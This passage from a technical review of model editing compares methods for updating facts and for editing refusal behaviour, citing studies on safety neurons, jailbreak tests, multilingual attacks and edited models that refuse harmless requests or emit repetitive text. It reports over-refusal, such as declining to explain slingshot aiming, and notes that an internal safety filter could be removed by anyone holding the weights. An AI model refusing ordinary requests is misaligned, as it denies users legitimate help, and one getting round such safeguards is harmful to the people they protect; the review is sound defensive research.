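Ren and colleagues argue that later layers depend on how these outputs are arranged relative to each other, so distortions can spread through the rest of the model. In the worst case, where every edit pushes a weak direction the same way, *Rₖ* grows in proportion to the number of edits. Edits that push it different ways would partly cancel out. Ren and colleagues also expect the directions themselves to shift after many edits, which could make the damage worse than this calculation predicts.

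Ren and colleagues describe a large *Rₖ* as a structural risk that need not lead to wrong answers. They do not assume that weak directions carry meaning, or that edits concentrate their changes in them. If later layers do not use a direction, even a very large relative change in it would do no harm.

### What happened over longer sequences

Ren and colleagues tested editing methods on ordinary models and on one that reasons before it answers, which a later section covers. They had the models write free-form answers and used another language model to judge whether the answers were right. Its verdicts matched human ones in 96 per cent of 250 sampled cases. The table shows reliability, in per cent, as they applied more ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

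| Method | 1 edit | 10 | 20 | 50 | 500 | 1,000 | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 80 | 73 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 79 | 74 | 73 | 75 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| MEND | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 83 | 83 | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |

MEMIT showed almost no sign of trouble before it failed, so a researcher who stopped at 500 edits would have concluded that it was stable. AlphaEdit, which uses null-space projection to protect chosen inputs, was the only one of these methods that did not fail by the end of the dataset. RECT scored 5.8 per cent at that point, so its way of limiting the size of each edit was not enough for a long sequence.

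The next table gives all four measures after the full sequence, together with the scores of the unedited model and of the retrieval baseline.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME and MEMIT | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| Retrieval | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

AlphaEdit lowered the model's locality score from 14.3 per cent to 8.4. An undamaged model should by definition score 100, so the test seems to have compared answers with a reference answer that the unedited model usually missed. If so, AlphaEdit caused a loss of about two-fifths, which is serious but much less than the raw score of 8.4 suggests. The edited model's portability was low, but more than twice that of the unedited model.

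AlphaEdit did worse on another dataset of false facts about well-known subjects. Reliability was 30.5 per cent, and locality fell from 30.2 in the unedited model to 1.3. Ren and colleagues could not get the method to work on Llama-2-7B-Chat or Mistral-7B. Its stability on one combination of model and dataset therefore does not guarantee stability on others.

### Retrieval and knowledge of events

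Retrieval had the highest average score in all of these comparisons on ordinary models. Its biggest advantage was in portability, where it scored 46.4 per cent and AlphaEdit scored 8.6. This makes sense because a model can combine a sentence in its prompt with other things it knows, while an edit mainly teaches it to produce a certain answer to a certain kind of question. Retrieval also leaves the weights unchanged, so even a thousand updates cannot damage the model the way repeated edits can.

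This comparison calls for some caution, partly because three of the five authors had proposed the retrieval method, Selective Contextual Reasoning, in an earlier paper. Retrieval can also have side effects. On the dataset of false facts, it reduced the locality of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 29.7 to 11.6 per cent, perhaps because it put irrelevant facts in the prompt. Still, retrieval had a large lead over the weight edits, and that lead held on models with 13 and 14 billion weights.

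Ren and colleagues also tested knowledge of events, which usually involve several connected facts. They used GPT-4o to break each event into triples (subject, relation and object), the form that factual edits need, and then edited these in one by one. The retrieval method used the original description. After the full sequence of edits, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct edited with AlphaEdit answered 14.2 per cent of the questions about the events correctly, compared with 7.1 per cent for the unedited model and 53.0 per cent with retrieval. AlphaEdit's locality fell from 56.7 to 20.0 per cent, while retrieval's was 50.9 per cent. ROME scored zero on both measures.

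The comparison was not entirely fair to the edits, because breaking an event into triples can lose information. In one example in the instructions to GPT-4o, a man founds a company in Bergen and appoints a chief executive, but the two triples in the sample answer leave out Bergen. No edit made from those triples could teach the model where he founded the company, while a model using retrieval would have that detail in the text. The lost information could explain some of the gap in correct answers, but not the damage to unrelated answers.

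A weight edit is therefore worth using to update facts only if it works better than retrieval. Retrieval is harder to apply to refusals, because there is no single statement to look up, and a jailbreak may be worded so that a search misses its harmful content.

### How well the explanation fits the damage

If weak directions explain the damage, performance should get worse as *Rₖ* rises. Ren and colleagues checked this with rank correlations, which range from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) to 1. For ROME, the correlations between *Rₖ* and the four measures of performance were between −0.86 and −0.91. For MEMIT, they were −0.96 for reliability, −0.73 for locality and −0.81 for portability, while the correlation with generalization (−0.42) could have been due to chance. For AlphaEdit, all four correlations could have been due to chance, and three were positive. The researchers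 suggest that AlphaEdit's projection keeps its changes away from existing knowledge.

Even the strong correlations are limited evidence. Each method has only a few data points (nine, judging by the reported significance levels), and each point is the same model after a different number of edits. Anything that grows with the number of edits will correlate with damage, even if it doesn't cause the damage.

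Comparing different methods after a single edit is a better test, and the results count against the explanation. In layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Rₖ* was above 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions for both ROME, which failed within 50 edits, and AlphaEdit, which did not fail over the whole dataset. MEND failed within ten edits, yet in the layers it changed, *Rₖ* was above 1 in at most 14 directions. Li and colleagues' general tests also showed almost no loss after one ROME or MEMIT edit, though in other models. An *Rₖ* above 1 in nearly every direction evidently does not mean that a model is about to fail.

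The averages are misleading too. For AlphaEdit in layer 15, the mean *Rₖ* was 20.9, but one direction, with a value of about 81,000, accounted for nearly all of it. The other 4,095 averaged about 1.1, which is roughly how much two unrelated prompts would differ in an unedited model if the outputs follow a bell curve. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also moved this layer's outputs by the same average distance, 2.64, although they calculate their edits differently. These measurements may include differences between prompts that no edit caused.

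The evidence that the directions themselves shift has a similar problem. Ren and colleagues compared the 2,000 strongest directions in layer 30 before and after AlphaEdit edits, on a scale from 0 (no match) to 1 (a close match). The score was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two, 0.936 after three and 0.002 after four. If the edits had steadily displaced the weaker directions, the match would not have recovered after the second edit.

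Changes in the ten strongest directions track the damage more closely. With ROME, their match score fell from 0.97 after 10 edits to 0.27 after 20 and 0.03 after 50, while reliability fell from 73 to 43 and then 2 per cent. With AlphaEdit, the score was still 0.96 at the end of the dataset. This suggests that a model fails when edits disrupt the directions it uses most, regardless of changes in the weak ones. A 2025 study by Nishi and colleagues, which used synthetic data, is consistent with this. Ren and colleagues summarize it as showing that editing can "shatter" the overall arrangement of a model's internal vectors, and that the amount of distortion correlates strongly with the loss of performance.

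Ren and colleagues call their explanation a falsifiable hypothesis and say it is no reason to reject weight editing altogether. The damage they measured doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

### Which edits disturb the most

Some facts should be more dangerous to edit than others, and ROME's formula shows one reason. Using the symbols of the previous section, the total squared disturbance that a ROME edit causes on ordinary text is

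*|r|² / (kᵀC⁻¹k)*

where |*r*| is the length of the wanted change. The disturbance therefore depends on how far the output has to move and on how much ordinary text uses the direction of the edited key.

In the earlier worked example, ordinary text produced the key (1, 0) nine times and the key (0, 1) once. The table compares ROME edits to three different keys, all with the same intended change.

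| Edited key | Size of the weight change, in units of \|*r*\| | Total squared disturbance, in units of \|*r*\|² |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), common in ordinary text | 1 | 9 |
| (0, 1), rare in ordinary text | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1), new | 0.91 | 0.9 |

The edits to the common and rare keys change the weights by the same amount, but the edit to the common key disturbs ordinary text nine times as much. Limiting the size of a weight change, as RECT does, therefore cannot fully protect other abilities. The damage also depends on which inputs share the edited key. This is a reason to worry about safety edits whose keys come from words such as "kill", which appear in many harmless sentences. A later section examines whether such edits make models refuse harmless requests.

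The formula covers only the disturbance within one layer, and only on text like the sample used to compute *C*, so experiments are needed to find out how later layers respond. Ren and colleagues separated "stubborn" errors, about which the model was confident, from "simple" ones. After 20 ROME edits, the model got 32 per cent of the stubborn facts right and 19 per cent of the simple ones. Locality was 3 per cent for stubborn errors and 2 per cent for simple ones, and after 50 edits it was zero for both. With AlphaEdit, locality after 100 edits was 11 per cent for stubborn errors and 12 per cent for simple ones. The model's confidence in its old answer was therefore somewhat related to whether an edit worked, but hardly at all to how much else the edit damaged.

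The content of an edit can also matter, since a single edit that inserts something harmful can worsen a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects.

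## Where safety behaviour is located in a network

Targeted editing requires choosing which small part of a model to change. When editing a fact, researchers can use its subject to guide the search. Refusals have no such subject, so researchers look for neurons that behave differently when a request is harmful or after safety training. They have found fairly small groups of neurons that can restore or strengthen refusals. It is less clear what else those neurons do and whether finding them leads to better edits.

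### Searching for safety neurons

The simplest way to locate safety behaviour is to compare a model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) picks neurons whose activations differ greatly between the two kinds of request and reliably separate them. But harmful and harmless requests also differ in subject and vocabulary, so a neuron that responds to the word "bomb" could be picked without playing any part in refusals.

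Comparing a model before and after safety training avoids this problem, because both versions can process the same text. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma models of about seven billion weights. They first trained each model on ordinary conversations, then safety-trained it on pairs of replies to prefer the less harmful one. Their training method learned a multiplier for each neuron's activation and left the original weights unchanged, so each neuron kept the same meaning in both versions.

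They then ran both versions on 200 prompts and the replies to them, about 40,000 tokens in all, and gave each neuron a change score:

*change score = √(average of (a′ − a)²)*

Here *a* is the neuron's activation before safety training and *a′* its activation after, and the average covers every token of the replies. Most neurons hardly changed, and in Llama 2 only 876 scored above 0.1.

A high score shows that safety training changed a neuron's activity, but the change might have no effect on the model's answers. To test for an effect, Chen and colleagues copied activations from the safety-trained model into the earlier one. For each token of the reply, they ran the safety-trained model on the text so far and recorded the activations of the chosen neurons. They then ran the earlier model on the same text, replaced its activations for those neurons with the recorded ones, and let it pick the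 next token.

Copying the 20,000 neurons with the highest change scores made the earlier models much safer. Those neurons made up 5.7 per cent of the total in Llama 2, 4.4 per cent in Mistral and 2.9 per cent in Gemma. Copying 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer, had no effect. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five different random seeds, the sets of safety neurons overlapped by more than 95 per cent.

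Chen and colleagues report that copying activations recovered over 90 per cent of the safety-trained model's performance. This figure is based on final scores, so it includes safety that the model already had before safety training. On the BeaverTails test, where lower scores are safer, Gemma scored −8.2 before safety training, −12.6 with copied activations and −13.6 after safety training. Copying reproduced 4.4 points of the 5.4-point improvement, or 81 per cent. The table gives the same calculation for all four tests.

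| Share of the safety gain restored, per cent | Llama 2 | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 102 | 97 | 81 |
| RedTeam | 104 | 87 | 67 |
| HarmBench | 81 | 82 | 71 |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80 | 74 | 77 |

These are still large effects for so few neurons, and they carried over to tests that Chen and colleagues had not used in the search. But the training method could adjust only feed-forward layers, so the experiment can't show how much of a model's safety would depend on attention heads if training could change every weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how full fine-tuning would affect their result.

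Copying activations also requires a safety-trained model to run alongside the other model and supply new activations for every token, so it is not an edit. After a permanent edit, the model would have to produce suitable activations on its own, on prompts nobody has seen yet.

### Enough for safety, but not only for safety

The copying experiment shows that these neurons are enough to restore most of the safety gain, but not that they do nothing else. Chen and colleagues checked which words the top neurons in Llama 2 promoted and found no obvious link to safety. One neuron promoted words about food, another conjunctions, and another closing brackets.

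To look for other uses, the researchers trained models on seven sets of preferences, covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and ranked the neurons by how much each kind of training changed them. The rankings for safety and helpfulness were very similar, but the rankings for reasoning and information extraction were much less similar to these. About 15,000 neurons were important for both safety and helpfulness, whereas two random sets of 20,000 neurons in Llama 2 would share only about 1,100.

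They then copied the activations of these shared neurons between a model trained to be safe and one trained to be helpful. The scores below come from two automatic judges.

| Model | Copied into the safe model: harmfulness | Copied into the safe model: helpfulness | Copied into the helpful model: harmfulness | Copied into the helpful model: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | +9.7 | +9.3 | −12.9 | −3.5 |
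| Mistral | +7.4 | +7.3 | −11.9 | −1.1 |
| Gemma | +2.8 | +2.1 | −8.3 | −2.9 |

In every case, either safety or helpfulness improved and the other got worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that this happens because the two require different activations from the same neurons. If so, any edit that changes a shared neuron in the same way on every input, such as multiplying its output by a constant, would involve some trade-off.

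However, the researchers measured both safety and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a set of questions for testing safety. Refusing a harmful question will usually look less helpful than answering it, so a trade-off on such questions is expected almost by definition. The experiment doesn't show that the safer models gave worse answers to ordinary questions. A neuron can also activate differently on harmful and harmless requests, so an edit that changes it only on harmful ones could in principle avoid the trade-off, even if every safety neuron were also a helpfulness neuron.

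Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found a similar entanglement in directions in the weights instead of single neurons. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the weights had changed most. If those directions were specific to safety, harmful training should interact with them differently from useful training.

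Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether safety has its own directions in the weights of five models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained models on either mathematics or harmful replies, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay in the main safety directions. Keeping these directions generally made the mathematics training more effective and the harmful training more harmful than keeping random ones did, though some of the differences were small. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were harmful and the rest were mathematics. Removing the main safety directions from the weight change reduced harmfulness no faster than removing random ones, and it reduced mathematical ability more. They conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions. The results are evidence against safety having its own set of directions, but a few neurons could still be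 enough to produce refusals.

### Adjusting chosen neurons

*NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches for safety neurons and for "utility" neurons, which support good answers to ordinary questions, and adjusts both. To find safety neurons, it takes a harmful question that the model would often refuse and adds an attack prompt that makes the model comply. It gradually moves each neuron's activation from its value without the attack prompt to its value with the prompt, and adds up the effect on the probability of a safe reply. A large positive total means that the neuron's response to the attack helps the model refuse. The method finds utility neurons in a similar way, using good answers to harmless questions.

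NeuronTune then learns a multiplier for each chosen neuron while the model's weights stay fixed. Multiplying a neuron's activation by 1.2 has the same effect as multiplying its column in the last feed-forward matrix by 1.2, so the learned multipliers could be merged into the weights. Training adjusts a copy of the multipliers on one set of examples, tests the copy on another set, and updates the original multipliers to improve the test result. It minimizes a weighted sum of errors on safety and utility.

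The table shows how often four models refused harmful questions combined with attack prompts from the SafeEdit test, and ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset.

| Model | Attacks refused, per cent | Ordinary requests refused, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 38.6 → 91.6 | 1 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 10.8 → 49.7 | 2 → 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.9 → 53.1 | 3 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 15.0 → 65.0 | 2 → 4 |

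The models refused substantially more attacks and almost no more ordinary requests, but three of them still failed to refuse between a third and a half of the attacks. The ordinary requests, from Alpaca, are easy to tell apart from harmful ones, so they don't test borderline cases as XSTest does. General abilities declined a little. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MMLU fell from 64.4 to 60.9 per cent, and its text became less fluent and less varied.

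Pan and colleagues also varied how many neurons they adjusted. With 500 utility neurons, raising the number of safety neurons from 500 to 2,000 increased refusals of attacks from 41 to 84 per cent. But this also raised refusals of ordinary requests from 1 to 7 per cent and made the text much more repetitive. Pan and colleagues suggest that overlap between the safety and utility neurons causes these side effects.

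They found a much smaller overlap than Chen and colleagues did, between 64 and 104 neurons depending on how many they selected. This is still more than chance, since two random sets of 2,000 neurons in this model would share about nine. But the studies used different search methods, models and definitions of usefulness. Which neurons count as "safety neurons" therefore depends on the search, and a claim about overlap holds only for the search that produced it.

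Pan and colleagues attribute the side effects of earlier methods to changing whole layers at once. As evidence, they used DINM, which edits a single layer, and varied how much of that layer it could change. When DINM could change 20 per cent of the layer's weights, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 99 per cent of attacks but also 86 per cent of ordinary requests. At 5 per cent, the model refused 43 per cent of attacks and 4 per cent of ordinary requests. NeuronTune's results on the same model were similar, at 50 and 3 per cent, so much of its improvement may come from making a smaller change, wherever that change is made.

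### Carrying safety into other languages

Models often refuse a request in English but comply with it in a language that makes up little of their training text. Liang and colleagues tried to fix this without further training. They first strengthened the activations of safety neurons they had found using English prompts. This made the models safer in several languages, but by widely varying amounts. Languages with little training text also shared fewer safety neurons with English, which may be why strengthening the English ones helped less in those languages.

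Their edit instead tries to make harmful requests in other languages produce the same activations in the safety neurons as harmful requests in English. It changes only the weights that lead into those neurons. The calculation looks for the change Δ that minimizes

*‖X*ₕ*Δ − D‖² + γ‖X*ₛ*Δ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *X*ₕ | The layer's inputs on harmful requests in the other language |
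| *D* | The gap between the neurons' current values and their English targets |
| *X*ₛ | The layer's inputs on harmless requests |
| *γ*, *λ* | Numbers that set how strongly to protect harmless requests and keep the edit small |

The edit must also have low rank, which limits it to a small number of directions. Without that limit, the solution is MEMIT's formula with harmless requests in place of Wikipedia text. Liang and colleagues call the middle term a null-space constraint, but it penalizes changes on harmless requests rather than forbidding them.

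The edit was tested on translations of 313 harmful requests that had not been used to calculate it. Another language model counted the unsafe replies.

| Unsafe replies out of 313 | English | Chinese | Japanese | Bengali | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 → 0 | 61 → 27 | 149 → 81 | 179 → 144 | 109 → 115 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 4 | 9 → 3 | 79 → 34 | 110 → 65 | 39 → 46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61 → 14 | 64 → 4 | 81 → 15 | 157 → 112 | 100 → 41 |
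| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 → 3 | 12 → 5 | 39 → 9 | 98 → 60 | 48 → 24 |

The edit reduced unsafe replies in every case except the two Llama models in Hebrew, where the small increases could be due to chance. Bengali had the most unsafe replies both before and after the edit. In Bengali, Qwen2.5-7B gave 60 unsafe replies after the edit, 25 after training with MPO (a method that uses multilingual preference data), and 11 after both.

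The models mostly kept their other abilities after the edit. Qwen2.5-7B's score went from 32.0 to 31.6 per cent on a multilingual test of school mathematics, and from 49.4 to 49.2 on a multilingual version of MMLU. Among the models in the table, Qwen2.5-3B's MMLU score fell the most, from 47.2 to 44.9. The MMLU test is little use for judging Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 26.5 per cent before the edit, about what guessing would give on questions with four options. Neither test can detect over-refusal.

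Liang and colleagues also tried the edit on neurons chosen by training a simple classifier to recognize harmful requests from the model's activations. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average attack success rate fell from 28.3 per cent to 14.9 per cent with these neurons and to 17.5 per cent with the original ones. The edit evidently doesn't depend on one way of finding safety neurons, which raises the question of how much their location matters.

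### Does finding the location help?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that knowing where a model stores a fact helped surprisingly little in choosing where to edit it. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew and used causal tracing, the method behind ROME, to measure how much each layer contributed to recalling each fact. They then edited the same facts at different layers to test whether edits worked best in the layers that contributed most, as they should if tracing finds the right place to edit.

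At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this only to 94.8 per cent.

These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works at almost every layer. Its average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, with other measures of success and with GPT-2 XL. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model recall them from noisy input like that used in tracing. The link between tracing and editing success was clearest with the noisy input,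 but even there tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest this happens because a model builds up its answer over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. Tracing may correctly show where a model keeps a fact without showing the best place to change it. They caution that they studied only short factual prompts and two fairly small models, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently.

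Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar result for truthfulness, which is closer to refusal because it is a general behaviour. An earlier study had found 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in Alpaca-7B, that seemed to control whether answers were true. Adjusting these heads with the earlier study's method worked much better than adjusting random heads. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible adjustment for each set, the random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training that could adjust every head. Of 24 randomly picked heads tested individually, five worked just as well.

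This limits what we can conclude from the random neurons in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Copying activations into them had no effect, so they probably held little of the effect of safety training. But a change designed for those neurons might still have made the model safer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason for careful controls: many methods for explaining networks, including some that test cause and effect, can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

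The location of an edit may matter more when the edit is more limited in what it can change. When Pan and colleagues removed NeuronTune's search for the right neurons, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused only 8.5 per cent of attacks, fewer than before the edit. NeuronTune works by multiplying the activations of neurons, so it needs neurons that already do something relevant. An edit that can add any vector to a layer's output can work in many more places.

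Location can also affect how long an edit lasts. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that edits guided by it were often no better than updating the whole model. They got better results by targeting the layers where a model looks up a fact, rather than the later parts that turn the fact into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they found these layers by checking where the sport first became readable from the model's activations.

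Researchers edited facts in three models with seven to nine billion weights, then tested the models with multiple-choice questions, a format they had not used for the edits. Edits to the lookup layers carried over to this format more than 40 percentage points better than edits elsewhere. The researchers also retrained each edited model on half of the original facts to see whether the other half came back. Up to 63 per cent of the old information returned after edits guided by causal tracing, compared with about 20 per cent after edits to the lookup layers. Probes of the models' activations suggested that this was because early layers still contained the original answer after the other edits.

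These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether edits worked at first, not whether they survived retraining. Edits to refusal behaviour could also pass an initial test without being robust. An edit that only changes how a model begins its reply might work on ordinary harmful requests but fail against a jailbreak that gets the model past its first words. This is a conjecture, because Guo and colleagues tested only facts. A later section describes a more direct test in mathematics, which compares training the same model with and without a restriction to the components that a search picked out.

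A complete account of how a model works would take much of the guesswork out of these searches, but interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have moved away from seeking one. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team historically aimed mainly to understand a model's mechanisms fully, but now concentrates more on work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. The reasons include a growing need to investigate misbehaviour and a concern that models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Some researchers still defend the original aim. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that most neurons can now be understood individually, even in models with trillions of weights,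 but presents this as a working hypothesis. If it is correct, researchers could check what a neuron does before editing it, instead of finding out from the side effects.

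## Editing a model to refuse harmful requests

A refusal edit needs a way to distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones. For this, researchers have used a few steps of training on one example, tied refusals to harmful words, or strengthened the parts of a model that already push it towards refusing. Each approach greatly reduced harmful answers in its designers' own tests. Further tests showed that edited models could stop giving useful answers to ordinary requests, or stop writing readable text, while their safety scores stayed high.

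### Training one matrix on one example

DINM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in their 2024 detoxification study, trains one feed-forward matrix for a few steps on a harmful question wrapped in an attack prompt, as an earlier section described. The training reduces the sum of two terms:

*c* × (−log of the probability of the safe reply) + (change in the answer to an ordinary question)

The number *c* sets the weight of the refusal. The second term is a KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's probabilities for a single ordinary question have moved from the original model's.

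To test the method, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called SafeEdit. They had GPT-4 write 60 harmful questions in each of nine categories and combined these with 48 attack prompts, some collected from websites and papers and others written themselves. They trained a classifier on human labels to judge whether each answer was safe, and it was about 97 per cent accurate. The table gives the percentage of safe answers for the unedited models, ordinary fine-tuning of one layer (FT-L), and DINM.

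| Test prompt | Llama-2-7B-Chat: unedited | FT-L | DINM | Mistral-7B: unedited | FT-L | DINM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edit's own prompt | 44.4 | 97.7 | 96.0 | 41.3 | 69.9 | 95.4 |
| Same question, no attack | 84.3 | 89.7 | 95.6 | 50.0 | 54.4 | 99.2 |
| Same question, new attack | 22.0 | 47.5 | 77.3 | 47.2 | 50.9 | 95.0 |
| New question, same attack | 46.6 | 96.5 | 96.6 | 43.3 | 59.9 | 99.6 |
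| New question, new attack | 21.2 | 38.8 | 77.5 | 48.7 | 51.8 | 93.6 |

DINM raised the average of the last four rows from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent on Llama-2 and from 47.3 to 96.8 per cent on Mistral. On Llama-2, fine-tuning did as well as DINM when the attack prompt stayed the same but much worse when it changed, so the fine-tuned model seems to have learned mainly to recognize the wording of one attack. DINM had a milder form of the same problem, as its score on Llama-2 dropped by about 19 points when the attack changed and hardly at all when the question changed.

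The edit made both models somewhat worse at other tasks. Mistral's score on a question-answering test fell from 51.2 to 47.5, and its summarization score fell by about a fifth, from 16.4 to 13.0. Llama-2's scores fell less, from 55.2 to 53.4 on question answering and from 22.3 to 20.2 on summarization. Both models' answers to harmful prompts also became less fluent, on a measure that falls when text is repetitive.

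### Losses that the general tests missed

By these scores, DINM seemed to do little harm to the models' other abilities. *Adaptive Detoxification* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly by giving a model harmless requests before and after the edit and measuring how similar in meaning the two answers were, on a scale up to 100.

After a DINM edit, the similarity was 13.6 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 3.9 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a better 66.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Yet Llama-3's question-answering score fell only from 64.8 to 63.0, and its summarization score from 25.8 to 25.2. A model can evidently do almost as well as before on such tests and still respond very differently to ordinary requests.

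Lu and colleagues call this over-editing and give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to aim better with a slingshot. Refusals may be only part of the problem, because the fluency of Llama-3's answers to harmless requests also fell from 7.9 to 1.2, which suggests that much of its output was repetitive.

Their own method, ToxEdit, makes the edit conditional:

1. A simple classifier reads the model's internal vector at the last token of the prompt and labels the prompt as harmful or harmless.
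2. If the label is "harmless", the model continues with its original feed-forward matrix.
3. If the label is "harmful", the model uses an edited copy of that matrix, which the editor has trained to produce refusals.

Lu and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer on 4,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless prompts and used the layer whose classifier performed best. They dropped DINM's penalty for changed answers because harmless prompts should never reach the edited copy. The table compares the two methods. "Attacks" is the average percentage of safe answers to prompts that differ from the one used for the edit.

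| Model | DINM: attacks | DINM: similarity on harmless requests | ToxEdit: attacks | ToxEdit: similarity on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.7 | 13.6 | 98.7 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 99.4 | 3.9 | 98.6 | 95.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 74.0 | 66.2 | 98.0 | 94.6 |

ToxEdit did far better on harmless requests, and better against attacks on two of the three models. However, Llama-2's summarization score fell from 22.3 to 19.4, slightly below its score with DINM. Lu and colleagues suspect that the edited models refused to summarize some of the test's texts, which would happen if the classifier mistook those texts for harmful prompts.

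The classifier also limits how well the method works against new attacks, because any harmful prompt it labels harmless goes to the original matrix. When Lu and colleagues left jailbreaks out of the classifier's training data, the share of safe answers to new questions with new attacks fell from 98.7 to 74.4 per cent. ToxEdit is therefore partly a filter inside the model. Because it leaves the original matrix unchanged, someone with the weights could undo it by removing the classifier and the edited copy.

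### Refusals or broken text?

A safety classifier usually doesn't flag meaningless text. If an edited model answers a question about hacking a cash machine with "Car. Car. Car.", the answer counts as safe even though the model hasn't refused. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) called this pseudo-detoxification and found that it was common.

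They edited six models using DINM and FT-M, another way of fine-tuning a single layer, and wrote a program to detect severe repetition. It flagged answers in which one token dominated, long stretches repeated, or the ending looped. It did not check for milder repetition or other kinds of nonsense, so it probably missed some broken answers.

In one test, the researchers ran DINM with 50 SafeEdit prompts, ten steps and a fairly high learning rate (the size of each training step). This eliminated nearly all unsafe answers, but Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Ministral-8B then produced almost only repetitive text. Only Qwen2-7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition.

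Dong and colleagues then tried five learning rates and between 1 and 15 training steps. Stronger edits generally reduced unsafe answers but increased repetitive ones, while very weak edits barely improved safety. FT-M showed the same trade-off, even on Qwen2-7B.

This casts doubt on the original DINM results, especially the 96.8 per cent for Mistral, although the settings may have differed. The loss of fluency that Wang and colleagues reported could have been an early sign of the same problem. A better score would count both unsafe and repetitive answers as failures, as Dong and colleagues did in the rest of their study. They also chose new settings for each model to keep this score low.

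#### Several edits in a row

DINM makes an edit from one example, but a developer who keeps finding new jailbreaks would want to make many edits. Dong and colleagues picked ten harmful prompts at random and edited the same model with DINM once for each prompt. After every edit, they tested the model on all ten prompts. If the edits worked together, the number of failures should have fallen steadily.

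| Model | Result as edits accumulated |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Failures fell steadily |
| Qwen2-7B | Improved at first, then got worse after more than eight edits |
| Ministral-8B | Unsafe answers increased |
| Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B | Severe repetition |

The test used only ten prompts in one random order, so the exact point at which a model failed means little. But four of the six models clearly got worse within ten edits, even with settings chosen to suit each model. A few dozen factual edits with ROME did similar damage.

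#### Other languages

Dong and colleagues also translated 100 test cases from English into eight other languages, including Chinese, Hindi, Bengali and Thai. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to translate the cases and judge the answers. When they edited and tested models in the same language, only DINM on Qwen2-7B worked consistently. On other models, DINM was much less effective, particularly in Bengali and Hindi, and it made Ministral less safe in some languages. FT-M was generally weaker than DINM and sometimes also reduced safety.

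Edits made in English mostly failed to protect models in other languages, though DINM on Qwen2-7B was again the main exception. The edit by Liang and colleagues, described in the previous section, worked better across languages, but it was calculated from harmful requests in the same language in which it was meant to protect the model.

Dong and colleagues tested two methods, both of which train a single layer by gradient descent. Their results therefore don't show whether least-squares edits, or edits spread over many components, would fail the same way.

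### Tying refusals to harmful words

*DELMAN* (Yi Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) used the least-squares update behind MEMIT, described earlier, to link harmful words to a refusal. GPT-4 picked the harmful words out of 200 requests and wrote five sentences for each word. The editor then averaged each word's key over its five sentences. The target was always "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that." The edit changed layers 7 and 8 in Llama-2 and Vicuna. The same group later extended the method to images under the name EVA, which uses the same calculation for text.

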